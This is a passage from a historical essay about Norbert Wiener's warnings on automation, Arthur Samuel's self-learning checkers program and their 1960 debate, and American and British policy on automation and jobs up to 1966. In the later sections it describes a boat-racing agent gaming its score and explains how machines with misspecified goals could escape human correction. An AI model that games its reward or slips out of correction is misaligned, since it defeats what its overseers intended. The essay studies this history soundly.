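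The offer to suppress the ideas is odd, because Wiener had said in *Cybernetics* that suppression was impossible and would only leave the work to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He gave Reuther almost the same warning, that other people would come up with the ideas whatever Wiener did. That left the union-owned business as the only serious proposal in the letter. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener thought he would have to look for an industrial group with a decent labour policy. He admitted that he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the results.

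The letter led to a longer exchange. The Walter P. Reuther Library's listing for the *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) describes copies of the two men's correspondence about labour and automated manufacturing from 1949 to 1952. The union did not start making control machines, and nobody suppressed the machines.

Wiener's dates were reasonable for the technology in at least one industry. Noble recounts that a digital computer began controlling a Texaco oil refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in 1959. Reuther's members first encountered a simpler kind of automation that did not need a computer. Del Harder, an executive at Ford, coined the word "automation" in 1947 for machinery that made parts and moved them along the production line.

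### "The Machine Age", 1949

Wiener nearly reached a much larger audience that same summer. In 1949 Lester Markel, Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, invited him to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would probably be like. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, recounts how the article was lost. Markel was dissatisfied with the first draft and asked for another. In August an editor decided that the first draft had some of the best material and asked Wiener to resend it so the paper could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico and had left his copy in his office at MIT. He gave up on the article rather than trouble several people to find the draft. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the *Times* published excerpts in May 2013.

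In the article, Wiener repeated his warning about jobs in stronger language. He wrote that if employers kept valuing people as they did then, the new machines would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also offered the rough rule that machines would be able to do anything people can do in a clear and intelligible way.

Near the end, Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked them to do, which might not be what people ought to have asked. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but his wish left out everything else he cared about. Machines that learn from experience would add another problem, because "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance".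 Wiener compared such a machine to a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle.

Markoff blames fumbles and missed opportunities for the loss of the article. Its warning stayed in an archive for 63 years, so politicians had no chance to respond to it, and 1949 is not a fair date from which to measure how long governments took to address loss of control.

The same stories appear in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and by the 1954 edition Wiener was describing the problem more exactly. He distinguished between a preference, which makes a machine likely to behave in a certain way, and a constraint, which fixes its behaviour permanently. A chess machine with the legal moves built in as constraints can learn new tactics but will always play chess. If the rules are also open to learning, Wiener warned, the machine may start doing something completely different without notice. He thought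 nobody should let a machine decide human conduct without first examining the laws by which it acts and finding its principles acceptable.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener made his best-known remarks on political power in reply to a reviewer. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect information about production, markets and the average psychology of the population, and use it to calculate how a situation was most likely to develop and which decision would be best.

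Dubarle based the idea on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. With such a machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every human game. Because it could beat any opponent, it could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and co-operation with its plans, without needing to use violence.

He did not expect the machine soon. It would have to handle an enormous amount of information quickly, and people would react to each result in ways that changed the rules of the game. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict the 1948 American presidential election. He thought predictions could become stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people willingly left their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state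 that made most people happy on average through deliberate injustice, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He suggested that teams working on cybernetics should recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Wiener quoted the review at length in his book and agreed that the danger was real. He thought it lay in a person or a group using such machines to increase their control over everyone else, since the machines were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. He also warned that political leaders might govern without the machine, using methods as narrow as if a machine had designed them.

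Wiener believed this was already happening. The mathematician Claude Shannon had suggested that a chess-playing machine could be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations, and Wiener reported that American government agencies were intent on applying game theory to military problems. He saw signs that the Soviet Union was studying it too. He thought each side had a group of officials who worked like a policy-making machine, although neither had an actual machine that made policy.

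Wiener's view was almost the reverse of what Turing told the '51 Society. Both men mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing used it to support his forecast that machines would take control, while Wiener called Butler's statements figures of speech and said that the danger came from what people did with machines. He wrote that machines could not *yet* take account of the vast range of possibilities in human life, and that this weakness had protected people *so far*. If machines lost that weakness, he would have much less reason to worry mainly about their owners. His fears about machines that learn show that he was already beginning to worry about the machines themselves.

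### What changed between 1950 and 1954

In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described the book as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. He meant organisations in which all orders come from above and nothing goes back up, an ideal he attributed to fascists, strong men in business, and government. In the closing pages, he accused American military and business leaders of copying Soviet propaganda methods, called the FBI a political censor, and described teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees as a new inquisition.

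Wiener shifted the emphasis in the revised edition of 1954, organising it around the role of chance in modern science. Most of the criticism of the United States is missing from the last pages, although a brief reference to McCarthyism remains, and a long discussion of dwindling resources is also gone. Heims misses the bluntness of the original. He thinks the political atmosphere gave the publisher a reason to prefer a safer book, because 1954 was the year of the security hearings against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the atomic bomb. Heims adds that Wiener must have agreed to the changes but was busy with other work and paid the revision little attention.

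Wiener had also become more hopeful about employers. He wrote that he had attended two large meetings with business managers since 1950 and was delighted that many of them understood the social dangers and their own responsibilities, so he was no longer "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before. In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* had reported his fear that Russia and the new machines might together bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair", in an article that the blog Afflictor has reprinted. The chapter on industry in the 1954 edition does not contain that phrase.

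Wiener's forecast had barely softened. He still warned of unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and still expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to come into full use in peacetime. He thought a major war would shorten this to five years or less, because governments would rush development as they had rushed radar, and industrialists could acquire the equipment afterwards.

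### Managers, readers and legislators

Wiener's warnings were widely available in print, unlike Turing's, which had been hard to find. *Cybernetics* came out in the autumn of 1948, and by the end of the year American intellectuals were discussing it avidly, according to American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago*, even though heavy mathematics begins around page 60. *The Human Use of Human Beings* presented the same ideas without the mathematics. The Society for the Advancement of Management gave a dinner in Wiener's honour in Manhattan. Time's report on the dinner, *Come the Revolution*, described him as a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen now listened.

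There is no sign that Wiener approached legislators directly. When he described whom he had tried to reach, he named union officials in 1948 and 1949 and managers in 1954, but no member of Congress. His only known contact with a senior official about the automatic factory is a 1940 conversation with Bush that he later recalled. He may have thought approaching Congress was pointless. Heims says that Wiener avoided government money to protect his independence. Wiener also called congressional committees an inquisition, so he was unlikely to ask one for help.

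Wiener wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work, unions to adopt a policy, managers to accept their obligations and the public to understand what was coming, but he did not propose any legislation. In 1954 he complained that industrialists always insisted new technology was none of the government's business. He evidently disagreed, but he did not say what the government should do.

A politician who read *Time* or the *Atlantic Monthly* could have known about Wiener by the end of 1948. The publication of *Cybernetics* that autumn is a better starting date for the warning about jobs than Turing's lecture of February 1947, because Wiener was writing for the public about factory and office workers in general.

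## Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn, 1959 to 1964

When Wiener first warned about learning machines, hardly any existed. By the end of the 1950s he had a real one to discuss, a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain) and improved with practice. Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM from 1949 to 1966 according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, developed it in his spare time. In 1955 he completed the first version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956.

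### How the checkers program worked

Samuel described the program in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. No computer could play checkers by trying every line of play. Samuel estimated that there were about 10^40 choices, which would take 10^21 centuries to work through at three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached.

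To calculate the score, the program worked out which side was ahead on each feature of the board and by how much, multiplied each result by a weight, and added the products. In an invented example, the sides have equal pieces, and the program is ahead by 3 on mobility (the number of squares it could move to) and behind by 2 on control of the centre. If the weights are 4 for mobility and 2 for control of the centre, the score is (3 × 4) − (2 × 2) = 8.

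Because the opponent could prevent the machine from reaching a good position, the program worked backwards from the furthest positions it had examined, assuming that the machine would always choose the move with the highest score and the opponent the move with the lowest. This produced a second score for the current position, which was more reliable than the first because it took account of what could happen next.

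Samuel used these better scores to correct the weights. If the position that scored 8 led, a move later, to one that scored 14 when the program looked ahead, the first score was probably too low. In this example, mobility had rightly raised the score and control of the centre had wrongly lowered it. The program tracked how often each feature moved the score in the right direction, gave the one with the best record the largest weight, and scaled the others down from there. It could also reverse the sign of a feature that kept moving the score the wrong way. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, regularly replacing the least useful one with another from the reserve list.

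The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This drastic change was meant to move Alpha away from settings that no small adjustment could improve.

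Samuel did not let the program change the weight it gave to having more pieces than the opponent, because that weight defined the task. He noted that if the weight's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. The program adjusted its other weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones. Without the fixed weight, it could have achieved perfect agreement by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board, while learning nothing about checkers.

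In a first series of 28 practice games, the program improved from extremely poor play to a level that fairly good amateurs called "tricky but beatable", and then to better than average. Samuel concluded that after 8 to 10 hours of play, a program could become better than the person who wrote it. But after the 28 games, it still had not learned to win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

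The program could overtake its author because Samuel didn't need to know the right weights, or even the right signs. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the machine used no technique beyond human understanding, but its speed, memory and accuracy let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. The program also had an easy opponent in Samuel, who admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that he was not a very good player. He added that this kind of learning soon levelled off, because it depended on a list of features that people had written.

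Later accounts often overstate the program's strength. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom the encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* ranks among America's best players of the time. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls him only a "self-described" master, and the analysis in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* shows that he missed a draw. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail in 1965, although it drew a hurried game with him in person. Chinook, built by a University of Alberta team, became the first program to win the world title in 1994.

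### Wiener's article in *Science*

Wiener gave a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and its journal published a version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), on 6 May 1960. Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, from which many people concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Turing had criticised a similar assurance in 1950 using an imagined child machine, but Wiener could point to an actual program that beat its programmer.

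Wiener argued that programs that learn showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, and that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He was right about prediction, since Samuel could not have listed his program's moves in advance. But the claim is misleading about control in the ordinary sense, because Samuel could stop the program, inspect its weights and restore an earlier version by hand whenever he liked.

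Wiener thought this kind of control might fail because machines work so quickly. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But if the machine finished its task in a minute and the analysis took a year, the criticism would arrive too late to matter. An off switch is useless to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

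Wiener also gave an industrial example, in which a bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. This example is weaker, because an owner could hardly overlook six months of unsold bottles, but it does show that a machine can do damage by carrying out a sensible-looking order for too long.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Masters want a slave to be intelligent enough to help and obedient enough to be safe, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suggested that a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. As machines became more capable, Wiener argued, the takeover that Samuel Butler had imagined would come closer. This is the least convincing part of the article, because the Greek had wants of his own before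 he was enslaved, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

### Winning a war game on points

Wiener's most durable argument was about the goals people give machines. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

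As an invented example, suppose a game awards 10 points for each enemy missile base destroyed and deducts 2 for each home city lost. The enemy has 10 bases and the home country has 20 cities.

| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Home cities lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited strike | 4 | 3 | 40 − 6 = 34 |
| All-out strike | 10 | 20 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

The machine chooses the all-out strike, which leaves the country with no cities. The points were supposed to represent the country's safety, but the plan that destroys it scores highest, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The officers who wrote the rules included a penalty for losing cities. They may have had exercises in mind in which one or two were at risk, and set the penalty far too low for a plan nobody had considered.

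If they raise the penalty to 6 points a city, the scores become 0, 22 and −20, and the machine selects the limited strike, which still loses three cities. At 14 points a city, it does not strike. Each correction is easy once somebody has seen the plan and objected to it, but a machine that searches more widely than its makers is likely to find plans they never thought to rule out.

Wiener applied his warning to machines that act too fast, or too irrevocably, for people to interfere. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger therefore requires both a badly chosen purpose and no chance to correct it, and an officer who read the plan before anyone acted on it would have that chance. Samuel's program could do little harm with a bad set of weights, since the worst result was a lost game and he could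 try again.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in an article he called a refutation. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the passage.

Samuel knew more than Wiener did about how a learning program behaves. In his first experiments the program learned erratically, and he found out why. One fault was that when an opponent blundered, the program attributed the sudden improvement in its position to its own features. Samuel changed the rule so that an unexpected improvement led to smaller corrections. After this and several other repairs, learning became much more stable. Whenever he managed to explain something strange in the program's behaviour, the cause was a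 rule he had written or the games it had played.

Samuel thought people would stay in control even as machines became more capable. He expected programs to modify their own rules, write other programs and even design more powerful computers, Burck reported. But he argued that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, and that showing it would require people to understand more than they did before. The one apparent exception he allowed was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night.

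This is a good answer to the argument from slavery and to anyone who took Butler's takeover as a story about rebellious machines. If a machine has no wants, it has no reason to resent its orders or to scheme against whoever gives them.

Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's other arguments. Samuel's defeats at checkers support Turing's point that a program can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise its author. His reply also offers no way to slow the machine down so that people can check it. His own paper supports Wiener's argument about purposes. A program playing give-away checkers has no will and produces nothing that Samuel did not put in, yet it becomes steadily more skilful at working against what he wanted. A machine without a will also cannot object to a foolish order.

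Samuel's confidence that human understanding would keep pace depended on his method. In 1959 he distinguished it from the neural-network approach, in which rewards and punishments shape connections that start out random. He thought neural networks might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices were a long way off. The leading AI systems of 2026 descend from that approach. Their developers do not write a list of 38 features and cannot read off what each learned weight means, so repairs like Samuel's are much harder.

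Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on an optimistic article that Wiener had written in 1952. He attributed the optimism partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited, and pointed out how far they had since improved. He nevertheless described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified". But if Wiener had felt safe because machines were weak, their improvement was a reason to take his later fears more seriously. The absence of a disaster by 1981 is also little evidence about machines that nobody had yet built.

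The dispute reached the newspapers. Freethink reproduces cuttings that include the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a 1960 story in which IBM experts gave assurances that electronic brains would not take over. An official following the subject would have seen a warning from Wiener, a famous mathematician, and within months a rebuttal from Samuel, who had built the machine in question. IBM had a commercial interest in calming its customers, but Samuel's real expertise gave governments a respectable reason to delay regulation.

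It is still better to date the warning about loss of control from Wiener's article of May 1960 than from Turing's broadcast of 1951. The article appeared in a leading journal and explained how control could fail even if no machine wanted power. But Wiener, like Turing, proposed nothing that officials could adopt. He asked scientists to imagine where the full use of their inventions might lead, and said it was not always better to use new powers as fast as possible.

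### What *God and Golem, Inc.* added

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book based partly on lectures he had given at Yale in January 1962. He conceded that Samuel had, in one sense, built all of the checkers program's intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of the program's new habits, Samuel would have beaten it easily. That does not necessarily follow, because a player can understand an opponent's method completely and still lose to superior speed. Unlike in 1960, Wiener also reported that Samuel was no expert at checkers and had learned to beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

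In the book, Wiener explains more clearly why a wrong purpose is worse in a machine than in ordinary life. People usually pursue a wish in stages. The feedback passes through them, so they can compare each result with what they hoped for and turn back if they dislike where they are going. They lose this chance if engineers build the whole feedback loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

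Wiener argued that failsafe devices would not be enough. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can design it to empty itself instead of exploding. This works against a danger that somebody has already recognised, but Wiener doubted that people would recognise the gravest dangers in advance.

He also thought people might hand over control willingly, because some admirers of machines, whom he called gadget worshippers, wanted to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions. He compared them to a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no one can be sure he fired a fatal shot. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness".

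Burck considered such warnings valid but one-sided. He thought business would not surrender its judgement to computers, because smarter competitors would quickly punish any company that did. This is a fair reply to the story of the bottle factory, but it doesn't address nuclear war, where a government might not survive its first mistake. Burck also reported that the writers David Johnson and Arthur Kobler were concerned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement.

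The nearest thing to a safeguard in the book is a human critic. Wiener thought that no set of formal rules could yet define a good translation, so he wanted an expert translator to teach the machine and choose among the versions it offered. Similarly, he thought a machine could help to pick out the evidence for a diagnosis, but a doctor should complete it, because a fixed policy that ran without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. A hospital or a regulator could use this principle, although Wiener did not turn it into a proposed law. He also saw that it would fail for nuclear war, because a critic needs experience and nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

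### Later evidence about badly specified purposes

People concerned about advanced AI later adopted the 1960 article as an early statement of their problem. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, points out how closely the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice resemble the forum's discussions of AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the sentence about purposes in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Wiener had wanted people to get the purpose right before starting the machine. For cases in which they can't, Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give the machines a reason to ask and to let people switch them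 off.

Researchers have since met the problem in working systems. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players did. Samuel could still say that the program had produced only what people had put in, since the researchers had chosen to reward the score. They noticed the mistake easily because anyone watching could see that the boat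 was not racing, but a bad plan whose results looked good would be harder to catch.

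## Governments take up automation and jobs, 1955 to 1966

In October 1955, Congress held hearings on Wiener's older warning that automatic machines would put people out of work. He and Samuel had not yet argued in *Science* about machines that learn. The hearings came seven years after *Cybernetics* was published and four years before the earliest date Wiener had given Walter Reuther for a crisis.

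### The hearings of October 1955

Under the Employment Act of 1946, a joint congressional committee studied employment and purchasing power. Early in 1955 Reuther, who by then led the CIO as well as the auto workers, told this committee that 41 workers on an automatic engine-block line did a job that had once taken 117. He warned of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" unless the government began planning for automation, according to Time's *AUTOMATION*. The next day Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950, even as dial phones spread.

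In March the committee assigned the question to a subcommittee led by Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas. Its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), lists 27 witnesses over nine days. Nearly half were company executives or engineers, and six were union officials, including Reuther. The Secretary of Labor also testified. The subcommittee described the hearings as the first congressional recognition of automation.

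Wiener was not among the listed witnesses, and his name does not appear in the report. Vannevar Bush, whom Wiener claimed to have told about the automatic factory in 1940, did testify, but the subcommittee quoted him mainly on the shortage of engineers. The subcommittee still used Wiener's central idea, describing feedback as essential to modern automation.

When Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks attacked "scaremongers" about automation in March 1955, Reuther demanded an apology and sent him a union pamphlet. The pamphlet recommended Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* and Karel Čapek's play about robots, *R.U.R.*, as further reading. Gabriel Kolko recounted this in *The CIO Faces Automation* a month before the hearings.

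Kolko also wrote that the unions' main demand of employers was a guaranteed annual wage. A company that laid off a worker with at least two years' service would top up the state's unemployment benefit to a full 40-hour pay cheque for up to a year. The CIO wanted the government to fund public works, improve social security, raise the minimum wage and make taxes more progressive, so that ordinary people could afford to buy what the new machines produced. Kolko noticed that the guaranteed wage made every new employee a possible future expense, which gave companies another reason to buy a machine instead.

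The subcommittee offered much less. It reported that no witness had opposed automation and that only a small, though conspicuous, fraction of workers would be directly involved. It expected little change for shipping clerks, salesmen and bus drivers, but it worried about middle-aged workers whose skills might become obsolete overnight and about towns that depended on one industry. Its greatest concern was a shortage of scientists and skilled labour at a time when the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States.

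It saw no need for broad economic legislation because the Employment Act already committed the government to keeping employment high. It recommended more education, a better public employment service and help for areas with persistent unemployment. It also told employers to treat retraining as part of the cost of automation. Congress had listened to Reuther's version of the warning about jobs and decided that a growing economy would take care of most of the problem.

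### The British report of 1956

In Britain, a minister told the House of Commons in July 1955 that the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research was studying how far automatic processes had spread and were likely to go, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of Parliament. The department published its report on 16 May 1956. Ellis Smith, a Labour MP, asked for an inquiry modelled on the American hearings and urged ministers to read Reuther's evidence. According to Hansard, the prime minister, Anthony Eden, replied that the government had studied the American report but preferred to use what it already knew rather than set up a formal investigation.

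Another MP complained on 29 May that the department's report was too technical for the workers who feared losing their jobs, and that it left out the social side of the subject. The government replied that a simplified version was coming. The House of Lords debated the report that October. British ministers took up automation promptly, but they mainly considered how industry could adopt it.

### The retraining law of 1962

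Automation became a more pressing subject in 1961, when American unemployment averaged 6.7%. President John F. Kennedy told Congress in May that large-scale unemployment during a recession was bad enough, but that during prosperity it would be intolerable. Four days later, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a Labor Department history, he sent Congress a bill to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation and other technological change.

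The bill became the Manpower Development and Training Act on 15 March 1962. It authorised $435 million for training unemployed people and improving the skills of the underemployed. The Act's text, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-415* (1962), explicitly mentioned automation and required the Secretary of Labor, among other duties, to promote information programmes on preventing and easing automation's undesirable effects on workers.

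The Act came thirteen and a half years after *Cybernetics*. It placed no limits on what a company could automate and gave no worker a right to keep a job. Wiener had not asked for such limits either. Whether the Act was a good response to his warning depended on why people were out of work.

If a town has 100 workers and 90 jobs, and five of the jobs stay empty because nobody has the right skills, 15 people are unemployed. Training can fill the five empty jobs, but the other ten people will stay unemployed unless somebody creates more jobs. Retraining alone could therefore solve the problem only if most unemployed people just lacked the skills for jobs that already existed. By the early 1960s, economists disagreed sharply about whether this was the case.

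### Machines or weak demand

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum describing three simultaneous revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum warned about cybernation. The committee was a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker.

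The group argued that people rely on wages to buy what industry makes. When a machine replaces a worker, the factory can produce as much as before, but the worker can afford less. Some goods go unsold, and the people who make them lose their jobs too. The group thought governments could no longer break this cycle in the usual ways, because machines were gaining abilities faster than many people could. It noted that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s, and estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out many who had given up looking.

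The group concluded that society should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition it proposed public works, cheap housing and a large expansion of education. It also suggested that the government use its licensing power to control the speed and direction of cybernation. This was the closest any of these proposals came to regulating the machines themselves. The group gave it only one sentence, however, and generally wanted more automation.

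Wiener had died a few days before the letter, and the memorandum does not name him. At least one signatory, Alice Mary Hilton, recognized its debt to him and dedicated to him the 1966 volume that contains Boggs's essay *The Negro and Cybernation*. A White House lawyer replied politely to the group that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

Economists on the other side agreed that machines displaced people, but blamed the high overall unemployment rate on weak demand. They argued that consumers, businesses and the government were not spending enough to employ everyone, and that the government could correct this by cutting taxes or spending more. The new commission adopted this position.

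### The National Commission, 1964 to 1966

Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its 14 members included Reuther and two other union leaders, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, and Whitney Young, head of the National Urban League. Thomas Watson of IBM joined in 1965 after another member died. He dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers, because his company sold them.

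The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It looked first for signs of a technological revolution. Output per hour of work in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year before 1947 and 3.2% a year since. The increase was substantial, but the commission saw no sharp break and expected none in the next ten years.

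They then explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. They expected output per hour across the economy to keep rising by about 2.8% a year, so employers would need that much less labour to produce the same amount. The labour force would grow by 1.9% a year, adding to the number of people looking for work. Working hours would fall by perhaps 0.4% a year, which would spread the work among more people. The economy therefore had to grow by about 4.3% a year (2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4) to stop unemployment from rising, but it had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long.

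Unemployment rises when productivity grows quickly or when output grows slowly, so either side of the dispute could cite the figure that supported its view. The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," and blamed slow growth because a government could correct it without giving up the benefits of better machines.

The stronger evidence came when demand grew faster. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 growth averaged 4.6% a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964. Unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965, although productivity was still rising. Employment grew by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, so unemployment did not fall merely because discouraged people stopped looking for work.

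The recovery also weakened the argument that new technology had left uneducated workers unemployable. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front. Education and racial discrimination affected a person's place in the queue, and total demand determined how far back employers had to go to find workers.

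The Commission rejected the idea that machines had caused mass unemployment, but it still wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. It also recommended a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which people who earn too little receive money from the tax system instead of paying into it. "The Triple Revolution" had called for a guaranteed income on the grounds that jobs were disappearing, whereas the Commission's reason was that some people could not work and the country was now rich enough to support them.

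Reuther signed the report, but he and four other members complained that it lacked urgency. He and some of those members also called for national economic planning, which the report did not explicitly recommend. Two business leaders objected instead that the report gave too little credit to technology.

### How falling unemployment closed the issue

Unemployment fell from an average of 6.7% in 1961 to 3.8% in 1966. It was 5.1% when Congress created the Commission and 4.0% when the members finished their work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the Commission's job had been to dispel the fear of technological unemployment. The improving economy had already eased much of that fear by the time the Commission reported.

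The fall in unemployment mattered politically because concern about automation had been mostly about job losses. A member of Congress could justify spending on displaced machinists when millions of people were looking for work. This was harder once employers were short of skilled labour and people were starting to worry about inflation, as the Commission's chairman observed. The 1962 training programme had begun with experienced workers displaced by automation, but it turned towards the needs of minorities as unemployment fell among white men, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983).

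The Vietnam War complicates this success. Military spending adds to demand, so its effect on unemployment supports the Commission's explanation, but it also made ordinary peacetime policy look more effective in 1966 than it would have without the war. The Commission warned against wartime prosperity followed by peacetime unemployment. Even when the national unemployment rate was low, a coal miner in a town without other employers could remain out of work.

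### How Wiener's forecast turned out

Wiener was wrong to expect a crisis between 1959 and 1969 that would be far worse than the depression of the 1930s. The Commission's figures also show that he misjudged which workers were most exposed.

| Kind of work | What Wiener expected | What had happened by the mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Automatic factories would need hardly any workers | About 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War in 1953 |
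| Office | Computers would take over routine clerical work | White-collar jobs had risen from 35% of employment in 1947 to 44% in 1964 |
| Farm | Weather, varied crops and large fields would partly protect labourers | The number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964 |

Jonah Sinick criticised Wiener's forecast in 2013, in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post written as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepted that more than a million American factory workers had lost their jobs in the first wave of automation. But unemployment had remained around 6% or 7% over the following decades, compared with about 20% in the Depression. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied on one persuasive argument and ignored the ways an economy adjusts.

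He quoted an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour to make and a bun takes one. Thirty units then produce ten hot dogs in buns, with twenty units spent on the hot dogs and ten on the buns. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same thirty units can produce fifteen of each. Five units of labour move from hot dogs to buns, nobody has to be unemployed, and there is more to eat.

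The example works if customers can afford the extra hot dogs and the displaced workers can learn to make buns. Government policy can help with both, as the Commission recommended. But the workers also need a job in which they are still worth employing. If a cheap machine can also make the buns and do whatever else those workers could have learned, they have no other job to move to.

A commenter on Sinick's post replied, in essence, that Wiener had predicted what would happen once machines could do the mental work of an average person, and that no such machines existed in the 1960s or in 2013. Sinick answered that Wiener seemed to expect this soon, and that this was why Wiener had approached the unions.

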